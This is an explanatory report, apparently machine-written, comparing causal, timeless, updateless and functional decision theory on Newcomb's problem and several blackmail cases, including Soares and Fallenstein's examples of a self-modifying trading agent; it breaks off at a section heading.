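# Timeless and updateless decision theory on blackmail, compared with causal decision theory

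## What are Newcomb's problem, causal decision theory and the blackmail game?

Decision theory studies how a person or other agent should choose when she is unsure what will result from her choice. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the leading account in philosophy, she should choose the act whose effects she expects to be best. Blackmail is a problem for this rule. Once threatened, a victim who follows CDT pays whenever paying would be less bad for her than the threatened harm, so a blackmailer who can foresee this has good reason to threaten her.

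Timeless decision theory (TDT), updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) are closely related and often lead to a different answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Wei Dai, Nate Soares and others developed them from 2009 on, mostly around the web forum LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. Someone who follows one of these theories considers what would result from being an agent who pays. Often the result is more threats, so she refuses. Critics reply that a victim who refuses when the threat is already under way may lose a great deal and gain nothing.

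Much of the argument depends on Newcomb's problem, an older puzzle about two boxes. Understanding the puzzle and the blackmail cases requires a few concepts from decision theory.

### Expected utility and the causal rule

In outline, the rival theories have the same rule, which is that an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility. An outcome's utility is a number that stands for how much the agent wants it. An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities (Schwarz, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*). A lottery ticket with a one-in-a-hundred chance of paying $500 has an expected value of $5, so an agent who cares only about money, and equally about every dollar, should buy it at $4 but not at $6. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) uses dollars to stand for utility throughout, and the figures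 below do the same.

Evidential and causal decision theory disagree about which probabilities to use. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an agent who may pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If we hear that she picked up the $1, we can infer that she probably had a reason; perhaps a man nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000. The chance that she did well is therefore rather high. But if she sees no such man and considers what would happen if she took the $1, she should conclude that she would end up $99 poorer than if she took the $100. The first line of reasoning uses an ordinary conditional probability, which measures what the act is evidence of. The second is about what the act would cause.

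Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats acts as evidence and recommends the act that would be the best news to learn one had done. CDT recommends the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, given what one has observed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls the first kind of act auspicious and the second efficacious.

To apply CDT the agent needs a picture of what causes what. The usual one comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It is a graph in which each node stands for some fact about the world and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. The agent first brings her beliefs up to date with everything she has observed. She then finds the node that stands for her own act, cuts every arrow that leads into it, and sets the node by hand to the act she is considering. Finally she follows the arrows that lead out of it and recalculates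 whatever lies downstream. Everything else stays as it was. Pearl writes this operation, an intervention, as "do". With it Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, can state the rule in one line. Choose the act *a* for which this sum is greatest:

U(a) = Σ P(s | do(Act = a)) · u(a, s)

The sum is over all possible states *s* of the world, and u(a, s) is the utility of doing *a* in state *s*. The formula for evidential decision theory is the same except that it has P(s | a) in place of P(s | do(Act = a)).

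Cutting the arrows separates an act's effects from the things it is only a sign of. A falling barometer is a sign of rain, but pushing the needle down by hand breaks its connection with the air pressure and doesn't affect the weather. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) call CDT the modern academic standard and say that statistics and economics use the same reasoning under the name of potential outcomes.

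### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to his colleagues in 1969, as Yudkowsky (2010) recounts in *Timeless Decision Theory*. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take either box B alone or both boxes.

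The contents of box B depend on a predictor, someone who forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses. The predictor put $1,000,000 into box B if she expected the agent to leave box A behind, and left box B empty if she expected the agent to take both. She has since gone away. Her past forecasts of this kind were right 99% of the time.

| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
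|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes does not depend on probabilities. Box B is already full or empty. If it is full, the agent gets $1,001,000 with both boxes and $1,000,000 with one. If it is empty, she gets $1,000 with both and nothing with one. Either way, she is $1,000 better off taking both. Yudkowsky suggests imagining that box B has no back, so that a friend can see into it but cannot signal to her. The friend sees either a million dollars or an empty box, and the agent's choice will not change what is there.

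This is an argument from dominance, the principle that one should choose an act if it turns out better than the alternative in every state the world might be in. A student might misapply this principle by reasoning that she should not study for an exam because, whether she is going to pass or fail, she would rather not have studied. She overlooks that studying affects whether she passes. Causal theorists therefore apply dominance only where the choice cannot causally affect the state, as in Newcomb's problem.

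The formula for CDT gives the same result. In the causal graph, the contents of box B are not downstream of the agent's act, so intervening on the act does not change the probability *p* that the box is full. Taking only box B is therefore worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is $1,000 more for any value of *p*.

The case for taking only box B starts from the predictor's record. If the agent takes only box B, the chance that it is full is 99%, and her expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she takes both boxes, the chance that box B is full is 1%, and her expected value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares print the first figure as $999,000 in one place, but give the correct $990,000 a few pages later.) People who take only box B usually leave much richer than people who take both. With these prizes,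 taking only box B has the higher expected value as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

The two calculations differ only in that the one-boxer lets the probability of a full box vary with her act, while the causal theorist holds it fixed. EDT recommends one-boxing because it would be good news to learn that one had left the $1,000 behind. Philosophers have argued about the problem since Nozick, and their positions don't divide neatly. For example, Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, reject the causal dominance principle but defend two-boxing on other grounds.

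A decision is a Newcomb-like problem if a prediction of the agent's choice has already settled something that she cannot causally affect. The predictor can be anyone who knows the agent well and has acted on that knowledge.

### Blackmail as a sequence of moves

A blackmailer who is good at judging people is a predictor of this kind, but blackmail has more steps than Newcomb's problem. First the blackmailer decides whether to make a threat. If she makes one, the victim decides whether to pay. If the victim refuses, the blackmailer decides whether to carry out the threat. The demand, *c*, is what the victim loses by paying, and the damage, *D*, is what the victim loses if the blackmailer carries out the threat.

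| What happens | Victim's result |
|---|---|
| The blackmailer makes no threat | 0 |
| She threatens and the victim pays | −c |
| She threatens, the victim refuses, she carries out the threat | −D |
| She threatens, the victim refuses, she drops the threat | 0 |

In the interesting cases, *D* is larger than *c*, often much larger. In ordinary blackmail, the blackmailer usually has nothing to gain from doing the damage after a refusal and may have something to lose, so the victim can reasonably doubt that the blackmailer will do it. The blackmail cases that decision theorists discuss often remove this doubt by no longer letting the blackmailer choose whether to do the damage after a refusal.

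A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. In the blackmail game, the victim will observe either a threat or no threat, and if there is no threat she has nothing to decide. So she has two policies to choose between, paying if threatened and refusing if threatened. If she might meet either a small demand or a large one, she has four, because she can pay or refuse in each case separately. Even if nobody ever threatens her, it may still be true that she would pay if threatened, and a careful blackmailer wants to know whether she would before making the first move.

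Soares and Fallenstein use the idea to distinguish two ways of deciding. In the first, which both CDT and EDT use, an agent takes in her observation and then looks for the best act in her situation. In the second, which they call policy selection, she works out which policy is best overall and then does whatever it assigns to the observation she has made. The two methods usually lead to the same act, but can lead to different ones when someone else has acted on a prediction of how the agent would respond to a particular observation.

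A precommitment is a binding step that an agent takes to fix a later act. The stock example is Ulysses, who has his crew tie him to the mast before the ship reaches the Sirens. A person who fears blackmail might put her money in the hands of a trustee, with orders never to release it to a blackmailer. Unlike a policy, which need only be true of the agent, a precommitment happens at a particular time and has effects of its own, so its timing matters. In Newcomb's problem, as Yudkowsky points out, a follower of CDT would make an irrevocable resolution to take only box B if he could do so before the predictor examined him, because the resolution would cause the predictor to fill the box. After the predictor has left, the same resolution would only cost him $1,000.

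Precommitment also has drawbacks. Yudkowsky borrows a game from the philosopher Edward McClennen in which one player moves first and the other second. The second player has a selfish move that gives him more whatever the first player does. The first player foresees it and plays safe, and each ends up with 2. If the first player didn't play safe and the second didn't make his selfish move, the first would get 4 and the second 3. The second player would therefore benefit from binding himself not to make the selfish move, even if doing so reduced his payoff to, say, 2.8. But if the first player doesn't know about the commitment, he still plays safe, and the second player, now unable to make his selfish move, gets 1, his worst result. A private resolution is enough with Newcomb's predictor, who can read the agent's intentions anyway, but it may not be enough against a blackmailer with ordinary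 powers of observation.

### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares combine these pieces in a blackmail case, which the rest of this report uses as its running example. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and the agent. She has written a computer program that, once started, will publish the information on the internet unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. The blackmailer cannot stop the program herself once it is running.

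The blackmailer would like the $1,000 but does not want to risk incriminating herself, so she runs the program only if she is quite sure that the agent will pay. She predicts the agent perfectly, and runs the program if and only if she predicts that the agent would pay on receiving the blackmail letter. The agent has now received the letter. Should the agent wire the $1,000?

Here *c* is $1,000 and *D* is $1,000,000. Only the agent can stop the program, so she cannot hope that the blackmailer will relent. The damage falls on both of them, which gives the blackmailer a strong motive to choose her victims carefully. If the blackmailer stood to gain $1,000 from a payment and lose $1,000,000 from a refusal, and cared only about the average result, she should start the program only when she was more than 99.9% sure of being paid. She tries to predict how the agent would respond to the letter,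 which is the agent's policy, but once the agent has the letter, she seems to have only an act left to choose. Read literally, the description also rules out the case in which the agent receives the letter and then refuses. That makes refusal an odd thing to deliberate about, and a good part of the later dispute is over how the agent should imagine it.

The case derives from one that Soares and Fallenstein call Counterfactual Blackmail. The victim is an artificial agent that has grown rich on the stock market, and the blackmailer is a researcher who has obtained its source code and can predict its behaviour perfectly. The researcher has a virus that would crash the market, costing the agent and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and the agent can stop it from activating only by wiring the researcher $100 million within that day. The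 researcher is very risk-averse and will release the virus only if quite sure of being paid. The structure is the same as in mechanical blackmail, but the demand is up to two thirds of the damage rather than a thousandth.

### Where the three theories came from

CDT has the victim pay in both cases. Timeless and updateless decision theory were meant to do better. Yudkowsky started LessWrong in February 2009, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*, and people there were soon discussing his "timeless" decision theory (TDT), which he had not published. On 13 August 2009, Wei Dai (2009) offered an alternative in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, where one reader commented that everybody kept mentioning TDT as though they knew what it was. Dai posted the alternative partly because he saw little hope that Yudkowsky's theory would appear any time soon.

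Dai's post contains the first version of UDT. The name came later, and it fits because the procedure he describes involves no explicit updating of beliefs on observations. In its developed form, UDT is the rule that one should act on the policy that looks best given one's beliefs before updating on observations. Dai moved from single acts to whole policies in a second post, in February 2010.

Yudkowsky replied within a week of the first post with a summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), and his long paper on TDT is dated 2010. Under TDT, an agent should choose as though she were setting the output of the computation she implements, wherever anyone runs or predicts that computation. In Newcomb's problem, she should therefore treat the predictor's forecast as a second place where the result of her reasoning appears.

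Soares and Fallenstein describe UDT as a combination of two ideas. The first is policy selection, which they trace to the philosopher David Gauthier's 1994 work. The second is that an agent who asks what would happen if she chose differently should imagine her decision algorithm producing a different output, and whatever depends on that output changing with it, rather than only her body moving differently. They credit the second to Yudkowsky and, independently, to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn.

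FDT is the version written up for academic philosophers. The name appears in two 2017 papers, and Soares and Levinstein call the theory a generalisation of UDT and a successor to TDT. An FDT agent asks which output of her decision function would yield the best outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares give a formula for comparing acts, but say in a footnote that they prefer a version in which the agent compares policies, and that the difference does not matter for the problems in their paper. That version has both of the ideas that went into UDT.

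## Why does causal decision theory pay the blackmailer?

Yudkowsky and Soares call their follower of CDT Carl. In mechanical blackmail, once Carl has the letter he is certain that the program is running. The prediction, the program and the letter all lie upstream of his choice, so all he can still affect is whether he loses the money and whether the secret comes out:

U(pay) = −$1,000

U(refuse) = −$1,000,000

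So Carl pays. An evidential theorist pays too, because once the letter has arrived, losing $1,000 is better news than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can follow this reasoning as well as Carl can, so she can infer that he is a safe target, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out. She can also infer that she could have asked for more, because the calculation gives the same result for any demand below $1,000,000.

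To work out the figure for refusing, Carl imagines holding the letter and refusing, which means imagining that a perfect predictor has made a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares think CDT goes wrong in general because its followers weigh their options by picturing scenarios in which reliable predictors fail at exactly the choice now being made. Carl imagines the mistake only to evaluate refusing. He actually expects to pay, and he expects that the blackmailer foresaw it.

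### Threats that Carl would ignore

Carl does not pay every blackmailer. Suppose there is no program, and the blackmailer threatens to publish the same secret herself unless Carl sends her $1,000. Publication would still cost each of them $1,000,000. If Carl refuses and she cares only about her own losses, she will not publish, because publishing would cost her $1,000,000 and gain her nothing. Carl foresees this, so he expects to lose $1,000 if he pays and nothing if he refuses, and he refuses.

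The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished threats of this kind from plain announcements in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). A firm that threatens to cut its price if a competitor does may only be describing what would then be in its interest. The blackmailer without a program threatens an act she would have no reason to carry out, either before or after a refusal. Schelling's example is a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10, and who is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot.

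Game theorists have a formal test for such threats. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only her own. In one Nash equilibrium of the game without the program, the blackmailer makes the threat and plans to publish if Carl refuses, and Carl plans to pay. Paying is Carl's best response to her plan, and she loses nothing by planning to publish, because he pays and she never has to do it.

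Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter concept in 1965 that rules this equilibrium out. His definition, as given in the encyclopedia article *Subgame Perfection*, requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, which is roughly any part of the game that starts from a later move, even if play never gets there. In the article's example, a firm stays out of a market because it believes the established firm would fight it, although the established firm would do better to accommodate a newcomer that had already entered. Selten first called equilibria that meet his definition "perfect", then renamed them "subgame perfect" in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975). In *Award ceremony speech*, given when Selten shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics, Mäler described the threats that the concept excludes as empty, since it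 would not be in the player's interest to carry them out. The blackmailer's threat is empty in this sense, because after Carl's refusal only she has a move left, and publishing is not her best one.

A real victim can seldom be sure of that. Let *q* be the probability that the blackmailer would do the damage after a refusal. Refusing then costs Carl *q* × *D* on average, and paying costs him *c*, so he pays when

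q > c / D

With a demand of $1,000 and damage of $1,000,000, Carl refuses only if he is more than 99.9% sure that the blackmailer would back down. A blackmailer with a slight reputation for spite could collect from him, so CDT protects its followers against little besides threats that are almost certainly empty. Schelling lists several ways to make a threat believable when carrying it out would hurt the threatener. She can stake her reputation on it, sign a contract with a third party, or hand the matter to an agent whose salary depends on carrying out the threat. She can also act vengeful, which is easiest for people who are vengeful.

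The program in mechanical blackmail raises *q* to 1. Schelling compares this sort of move to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance". The two parties to an accident may lose the power to prevent it at different times, and a bargainer who gives up her power first leaves the other party to decide the outcome. If one driver speeds up until he can't stop, and a second driver realises it, the second driver has to yield. The blackmailer has put Carl in the second driver's position.

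When the blackmailer has the program, Carl pays under the same test of subgame perfection. Once the program starts, only Carl has a move left, and his best move is to pay. The blackmailer foresees this and starts the program. If Carl had announced beforehand that he would never pay, his would have been the empty threat, because he would have had no interest in carrying it out once the program was running.

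### What Carl would pay to bind himself

Suppose that Carl hears about the blackmailer the day before she examines him, and that someone offers him a contract that would prevent him from paying her. If he doesn't sign, he will pay when the letter comes, she will predict this, and he will lose $1,000. If he signs, she will predict that he won't pay, so she won't start the program. Under CDT, he should buy the contract at any price below $1,000, because signing it is one of the causes of her prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares note that both Carl and his evidential counterpart would pay for such an opportunity.

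The contract is worth less to Carl if he is less sure that the blackmailer will turn up, or that she will spare people who would refuse to pay. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that she will turn up, the contract is worth $100. If she will certainly turn up but wrongly starts the program against one in every 2,000 people who would refuse, signing leaves Carl with an expected loss of $500, which reduces the contract's value to $500. If she makes that mistake with one in every 1,000, the contract is worth nothing.

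The contract's value changes far more with time. Once the program is running, a person who cannot pay loses $1,000,000 instead of $1,000, so Carl would now pay up to $999,000 to get out of the same contract. His preferences are the same as the day before, but the contract can no longer affect the prediction.

Schelling's advice to people who fear a threat rests on the same point about timing. He writes that they should show disbelief or obstinacy before the other side has committed itself. Once it has, being out of town when its messenger arrives does no good. His examples are mostly routine arrangements made in advance. Police carry numbered traffic tickets that nobody can erase, so an officer who writes down the licence number before speaking to the driver can no longer let the driver off. At Yale, where Schelling taught, instructors could not change a grade once it was on record. Some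 trucks carried signs telling would-be robbers that the driver could not control the alarm and the locks.

In Schelling's view, contracts are weaker than they look because the third party may agree to release the person who signed. He imagines a house buyer who makes an enforceable bet that he will pay no more than $16,000. The seller can offer the other party to the bet a modest sum to call it off. Carl's third party would face even more pressure. If the program were somehow running, Carl and the blackmailer would each lose $1,000,000 unless Carl paid, so both would beg the third party to let him. A blackmailer who predicts perfectly would also predict the third party's response, so the contract is worth its $1,000 only if the third party would refuse them both.

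### Counterfactual Blackmail

In Counterfactual Blackmail, the case of the stock-trading agent and the virus, the researcher demands $100 million and the agent stands to lose at least $150 million. Under CDT, the agent pays if it thinks the damage is more than two-thirds likely without payment. Once the researcher has released the virus, the damage is certain unless the agent pays, so it pays. As Soares and Fallenstein describe its reasoning, the agent would have preferred no virus, but the virus is there, and refusing is worse than paying. The researcher can see this reasoning in the source code and therefore releases the virus. If the code had led the agent to refuse, the researcher would not have released the virus and the agent would have kept its $100 million.

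Soares and Fallenstein then consider a programmer who is deciding what kind of agent to place in this situation. Under CDT, she should build one that refuses to pay. Her choice of code determines what the researcher later reads, so building an agent that refuses causes the virus to stay unreleased. A programmer who follows CDT and wants a machine to look after her money should therefore not build one that follows CDT.

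The two verdicts are consistent because the programmer intervenes on the code, which affects the prediction, while the machine intervenes only on the payment, which comes after it. Soares and Fallenstein nevertheless count the difference against CDT. They want a procedure that identifies the best available action, and they argue that an agent should act as it would have precommitted to, which leads them to policy selection.

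### What a self-modifying agent becomes

Soares and Fallenstein take seriously the idea that a machine that can rewrite itself might correct its programmer's mistake, because programmers would then not have to work out the right decision theory themselves. An intelligent system has reasons to improve how it makes decisions, and a CDT agent about to face a problem where CDT does badly will see that it should stop following CDT. This leaves open what the agent will replace CDT with.

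They answer it with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A self-modifying agent will play against an exact copy of itself. At time 1 it can rewrite its code, and at time 2 someone copies it. At time 3 each of the two agents has another chance to rewrite its code, and at time 4 they play.

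At time 1, the agent can cause the later copy to cooperate by rewriting itself to cooperate. It expects 2 if it makes the change and 1 if it doesn't, so under CDT it makes the change. If it misses this chance, the copy already exists by time 3, and nothing the agent does to itself has any causal effect on the copy. Whatever the copy does, the agent gets 1 more by defecting, so it leaves its code alone. The copy reasons in the same way, so both defect and each gets 1. The agent has the same goals and follows the same theory at both times, but at time 3 it can no longer causally affect what the copy does.

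An agent that follows CDT at time 1 can foresee this and will want to prevent it. According to Soares and Fallenstein, it should rewrite itself so that from then on it does what a causal calculation made at the moment of rewriting would have found best. It will then do well in every Newcomb-like problem that begins after that moment, but as badly as before in problems that began earlier.

Suppose the agent rewrites itself on a Tuesday. It will then refuse a blackmailer who copies its code on Wednesday and bases her prediction on that copy, because on Tuesday the agent could still affect what she would find. It will pay a blackmailer who bases her prediction on Monday's code, whether she copied it on Monday or got it from an old backup on Wednesday, because the rewrite could not affect that code.

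### Retro Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein build a second blackmail case on this weakness. In Retro Blackmail, the virus and the sums are much as before, but the code the researcher has obtained is the agent's original source code. The agent, which knows the whole situation, then has a chance to modify itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher knows this and has to allow for it when predicting what the agent will do.

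The modification on offer is a patch that would make the agent refuse. If the original code were such that an agent running it would adopt the patch, the researcher could work this out from the code and would not release the virus. The agent would then lose nothing. But an agent that follows CDT asks what its own adoption of the patch would cause. The researcher's prediction depends on how the stolen copy would behave, and the agent cannot causally affect the stolen copy. From the agent's point of view there are four possibilities:

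| | The copy would adopt the patch, so there is no virus | The copy would decline it, so there is a virus |
|---|---|---|
| The agent adopts the patch | $0 | −$150 million |
| The agent declines the patch | $0 | −$100 million |

Declining is never worse and may be $50 million better, so the agent declines. This reasoning is nearly the same as the dominance argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, except that the unknown is the copy's behaviour rather than the contents of box B. The copy runs the same code and would also decline, and the researcher releases the virus and collects $100 million.

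In Soares and Fallenstein's example, the agent declines the patch even when it can adopt it before anyone has stolen anything. It knows that a future blackmailer would work from its original code, which no change to its present code can alter. The same holds at every moment from the agent's creation onwards. Only someone acting before that, such as the programmer, can causally affect the original code, and under CDT the programmer should write code that refuses to pay.

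The agent may even pay to keep the patch away. Let *p* be the agent's probability that the copy would decline the patch. The patch makes a difference only in that case, where it raises the loss from $100 million to $150 million. The agent should therefore pay up to *p* × $50 million to avoid it. Soares and Fallenstein mention in a footnote that an agent about to face Retro Blackmail might pay $49 million. This requires *p* to be above 0.98, and they say only that *p* could consistently be 1, depending on how one draws the causal graph. An agent that was unsure what the copy would do would pay less, and one that was certain the copy would adopt the patch would pay nothing.

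When *p* is 1, the agent's belief is correct, since the copy does decline. The agent spends $49 million to avoid the patch and $100 million to stop the virus, and regards this $149 million as a saving of $1 million. An agent whose original code led it to adopt the patch would have lost nothing. Soares and Fallenstein want a theory under which the agent reasons that the copy, being an instance of itself, will reach the same conclusion it does, so if it adopts the patch, the copy will too.

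### The causal theorist's reply

Yudkowsky and Soares draw a general argument from cases like Carl's contract. They hold that if it is rational to precommit to something, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had precommitted. Precommitting takes foresight and often money, and an agent who acted as she would have bound herself to act would get the benefit without needing either. They add that a correct theory of rational choice should endorse its own use, whereas agents who follow CDT would abandon it for future problems as soon as they could.

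A causal theorist can agree that Carl had good reason to sign the contract the day before and still deny that he now has a reason to refuse to pay. Signing and refusing are different acts with different effects. Signing stops the blackmailer from starting the program, but refusing after the letter has arrived prevents nothing and costs Carl $999,000 more than paying. Yudkowsky and Soares report that the philosophers Burgess and Joyce take this position and hold that it can be rational to want one thing in advance and do another when the time comes.

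Retro Blackmail is different because the agent never wants to bind itself, so paying doesn't conflict with any earlier wish. The only complaint is that the agent loses $100 million that an agent with different code would have kept. A causal theorist can reply that nothing the agent could do would have changed the code it started with.

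## What is timeless decision theory, and does it refuse to pay?

The agent in Retro Blackmail assumes it cannot influence the stolen copy's choice, although the copy runs the same code and will reach the same answer. Timeless decision theory (TDT) changes the causal graph so that the two choices vary together.

### Two calculators

Yudkowsky introduces the change with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, that are about to compute 678 × 987 at the same moment. You have inspected both, transistor by transistor, and know that they work, but you haven't done the multiplication yourself. Someone trustworthy tells you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you give each a probability of 50%.

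An ordinary causal graph gives the wrong answer here. The calculators are alike because they came from the same factory, but you already know their present state completely, so learning more about the factory would not help you. No signal can pass between them in time. The graph therefore treats the two displays as independent, which implies a 25% chance that the calculator in Mongolia shows 669,186 while the one on Neptune shows 669,168. A bet that paid $100 in that event would then be worth $25, but Yudkowsky points out that you would not pay ten cents for it.

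The graph lacks a node for the product. Yudkowsky adds one, with an arrow to each display. Arithmetic fixes its value, but you don't know it, and your uncertainty about it carries over to both displays. He warns against reading the new arrows as physical causes. The node represents ignorance about mathematics, which behaves in the graph like ignorance about an unseen common cause. Yudkowsky and Soares later named the relation between the displays subjunctive dependence. Both displays depend on the output of the same function, and neither causes the other.

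### The agent's choice as an output

TDT applies the same idea to the agent. Her graph contains a node for the output of the computation that makes her decision. Arrows run from it to her act, and also to the act or forecast of anyone else who runs or predicts that computation. To evaluate an option, she sets the output node to that option, instead of setting her act, and recalculates whatever lies downstream. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* the rule is, in slightly different notation, to choose the *a* for which this sum is greatest:

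V(a) = Σ P(Output = a □→ o | rest of the universe) · u(o)

The sum is over outcomes *o*, and "Output = a □→ o" means that *o* would result if this computation produced *a*. CDT's formula uses the act in place of the output.

Yudkowsky illustrates the rule with a version of Newcomb's problem that specifies how the predictor works. Andy's mind runs on a computer, so an experimenter can copy it exactly. Around 7 a.m. she copies him, plays the copy the same recorded instructions that Andy will hear, sees which boxes the copy takes, and fills box B or leaves it empty accordingly. When Andy chooses at 8 a.m., the box is already full or empty, as in the original problem. But unless the hardware fails, Andy and his copy must make the same choice, just as the two calculators must show the same product.

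If Andy sets the output to "take only box B", the copy takes only box B, the experimenter fills it, and Andy gets $1,000,000. If he sets it to "take both", he gets $1,000. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the output doesn't fully determine the forecast, and the two options have expected values of $990,000 and $11,000, the same figures that EDT gives.

### Smoking and chewing gum

TDT and EDT agree here, and the usual test of whether they are the same theory is the smoking lesion. Smoking is harmless in this example, but a lesion causes both a desire to smoke and cancer. Someone who enjoys smoking has no reason to stop, but learning that she smokes would be bad news because it would suggest that she has the lesion. Under EDT, she apparently should not smoke.

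Smoking causes cancer in real life, so Yudkowsky uses chewing gum instead. In his version, a gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum. Chewing gum gives some protection against the abscesses. The table shows the chance of dying.

| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% | 99% |
| Lacks the gene | 8% | 11% |

Suppose that 90% of chewers have the gene and only 10% of other people do. Then about 81% of chewers die of an abscess, against 20% of the others. (Yudkowsky gives overall rates of 90% and 10%, but his table rules these out, since the rate among chewers can't exceed 89%.) EDT recommends avoiding gum because chewers die at the higher rate. CDT recommends chewing it because gum lowers a person's risk whether or not she has the gene.

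A TDT agent also chews the gum. The gene may affect which computation she runs, for instance by giving her a taste for gum, but whether she has the gene does not depend on the computation's output. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* has her treat the starting state of her own decision process as known. Given that state, her decision is no further evidence about the gene, so the probability that she has it stays the same whichever output she considers. In Newcomb's problem, her decision and the prediction remain linked even when the starting state is known, just as you still expected the two calculators' displays to match when you knew everything about their starting states.

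Defenders of EDT have tried something similar. According to the philosopher Ellery Eells's "tickle defence", the agent notices her craving for gum, which is already evidence that she has the gene, so chewing the gum gives her no further evidence that she has it. But Eells also argued that an evidential agent who reasoned this way would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky wanted a theory that recommends chewing the gum but still lets the agent win the million.

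### Two precommitments

When Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem, he asked one-boxers how it differed from cases like the gum. In both, one act is better whatever the hidden fact is, but choosing that act is evidence that the hidden fact is unfavorable. Yudkowsky answers by asking what a follower of CDT would bind himself to do if he learned of each problem in advance. Before the predictor examined him, he would gladly pay for a device that forced him to take only box B. He would refuse a device that stopped him from chewing gum, even if it were free, because it could not change his genes and would raise his risk of dying by 10 percentage points if he had the gene and by 3 if he didn't. The problems therefore differ even by the standards of CDT. In each, a TDT agent does at the time of choice what a causal agent would have bound himself to do in advance.

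Evidential agents have the opposite problem. In a puzzle that Yudkowsky calls Newcomb's Soda, a woman in a clinical trial drinks one of two sodas without knowing which. One produces an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and everyone who drinks it will later receive $1,000,000. The other produces an unconscious desire for vanilla. She then chooses an ice cream, and gets an extra $1,000 if she eats vanilla. Half the subjects drink each soda, and 90% of those who choose each flavour drank the matching soda.

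When she has to choose, chocolate has an expected value of $900,000 under EDT and vanilla has $101,000. But a binding promise made before she drank the soda would have been no evidence about which soda she would get. Under EDT, a promise to eat chocolate would then have been worth $500,000 and a promise to eat vanilla $501,000, so she would have promised to eat vanilla. Yudkowsky gave this puzzle and Newcomb's problem to four friends who had not heard of either. Three said they would take only box B, and all four settled on vanilla, although one had first said chocolate. He admits the sample is very small, but the three one-boxers' answers fit neither CDT nor EDT.

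A causal theorist can reply, as with Carl's contract, that committing early and choosing late have different effects. Yudkowsky accepts this but thinks we should compare results. Someone who decides on the spot to leave the $1,000 behind gets the same million as someone who decided to a week earlier. He concedes that this is the original disagreement, thinly disguised, because a causal theorist cares whether the decision caused the million or was only correlated with it.

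By this test, blackmail is more like Newcomb's problem than the chewing-gum problem, because Carl would have paid up to $1,000 for a contract that stopped him from paying the blackmailer. But the agent in Newcomb's problem cannot see into box B, whereas the victim of mechanical blackmail has already read the letter.

### Two ways to treat the letter

A TDT agent who receives the letter can draw a graph in which the output node stands for what her computation produces when given such a letter. One arrow runs from this node to her payment, and another runs to the blackmailer's prediction and from there to the program and the letter. The blackmailer can work out the output without ever sending a letter, just as one can work out 678 × 987 without a calculator.

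Suppose the agent treats the letter as settled. The program is running regardless of what her computation produces, so paying costs her $1,000 and refusing costs her $1,000,000. She pays, as Carl does. The new node makes no difference because it could only have helped her by affecting the prediction, and holding the letter fixed rules that out.

Suppose instead that the agent recalculates everything that depends on the output, including the letter. She then refuses to pay. If the output is "pay", the blackmailer foresees it and starts the program, and the agent loses $1,000. If the output is "refuse", the blackmailer foresees that too and doesn't start the program or send a letter, so the agent loses nothing.

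| How she treats the letter | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Holds it fixed | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Recalculates it | −$1,000 | $0 |

The $0 describes a day on which no letter came, which may look strange to someone holding the letter. Pearl's methods allow two calculations. The first finds the probability of a result given both an intervention and an observation, so the observation stays fixed. With a perfect predictor, this probability is undefined for refusing, because nobody who would refuse gets a letter. If the predictor makes even one mistake in a million, the calculation gives the figures in the table's first row. In the second, counterfactual calculation, the agent uses the observation to learn about background conditions, such as the fact that there is a blackmailer, then makes the intervention and recalculates everything downstream of it.

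The formula in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* can be read two ways. It is written as a counterfactual, which suggests recalculating whether the letter would have been sent. But it also takes the rest of the universe as given, which could well include a letter already on the table.

### Which reading fits Yudkowsky's other claims?

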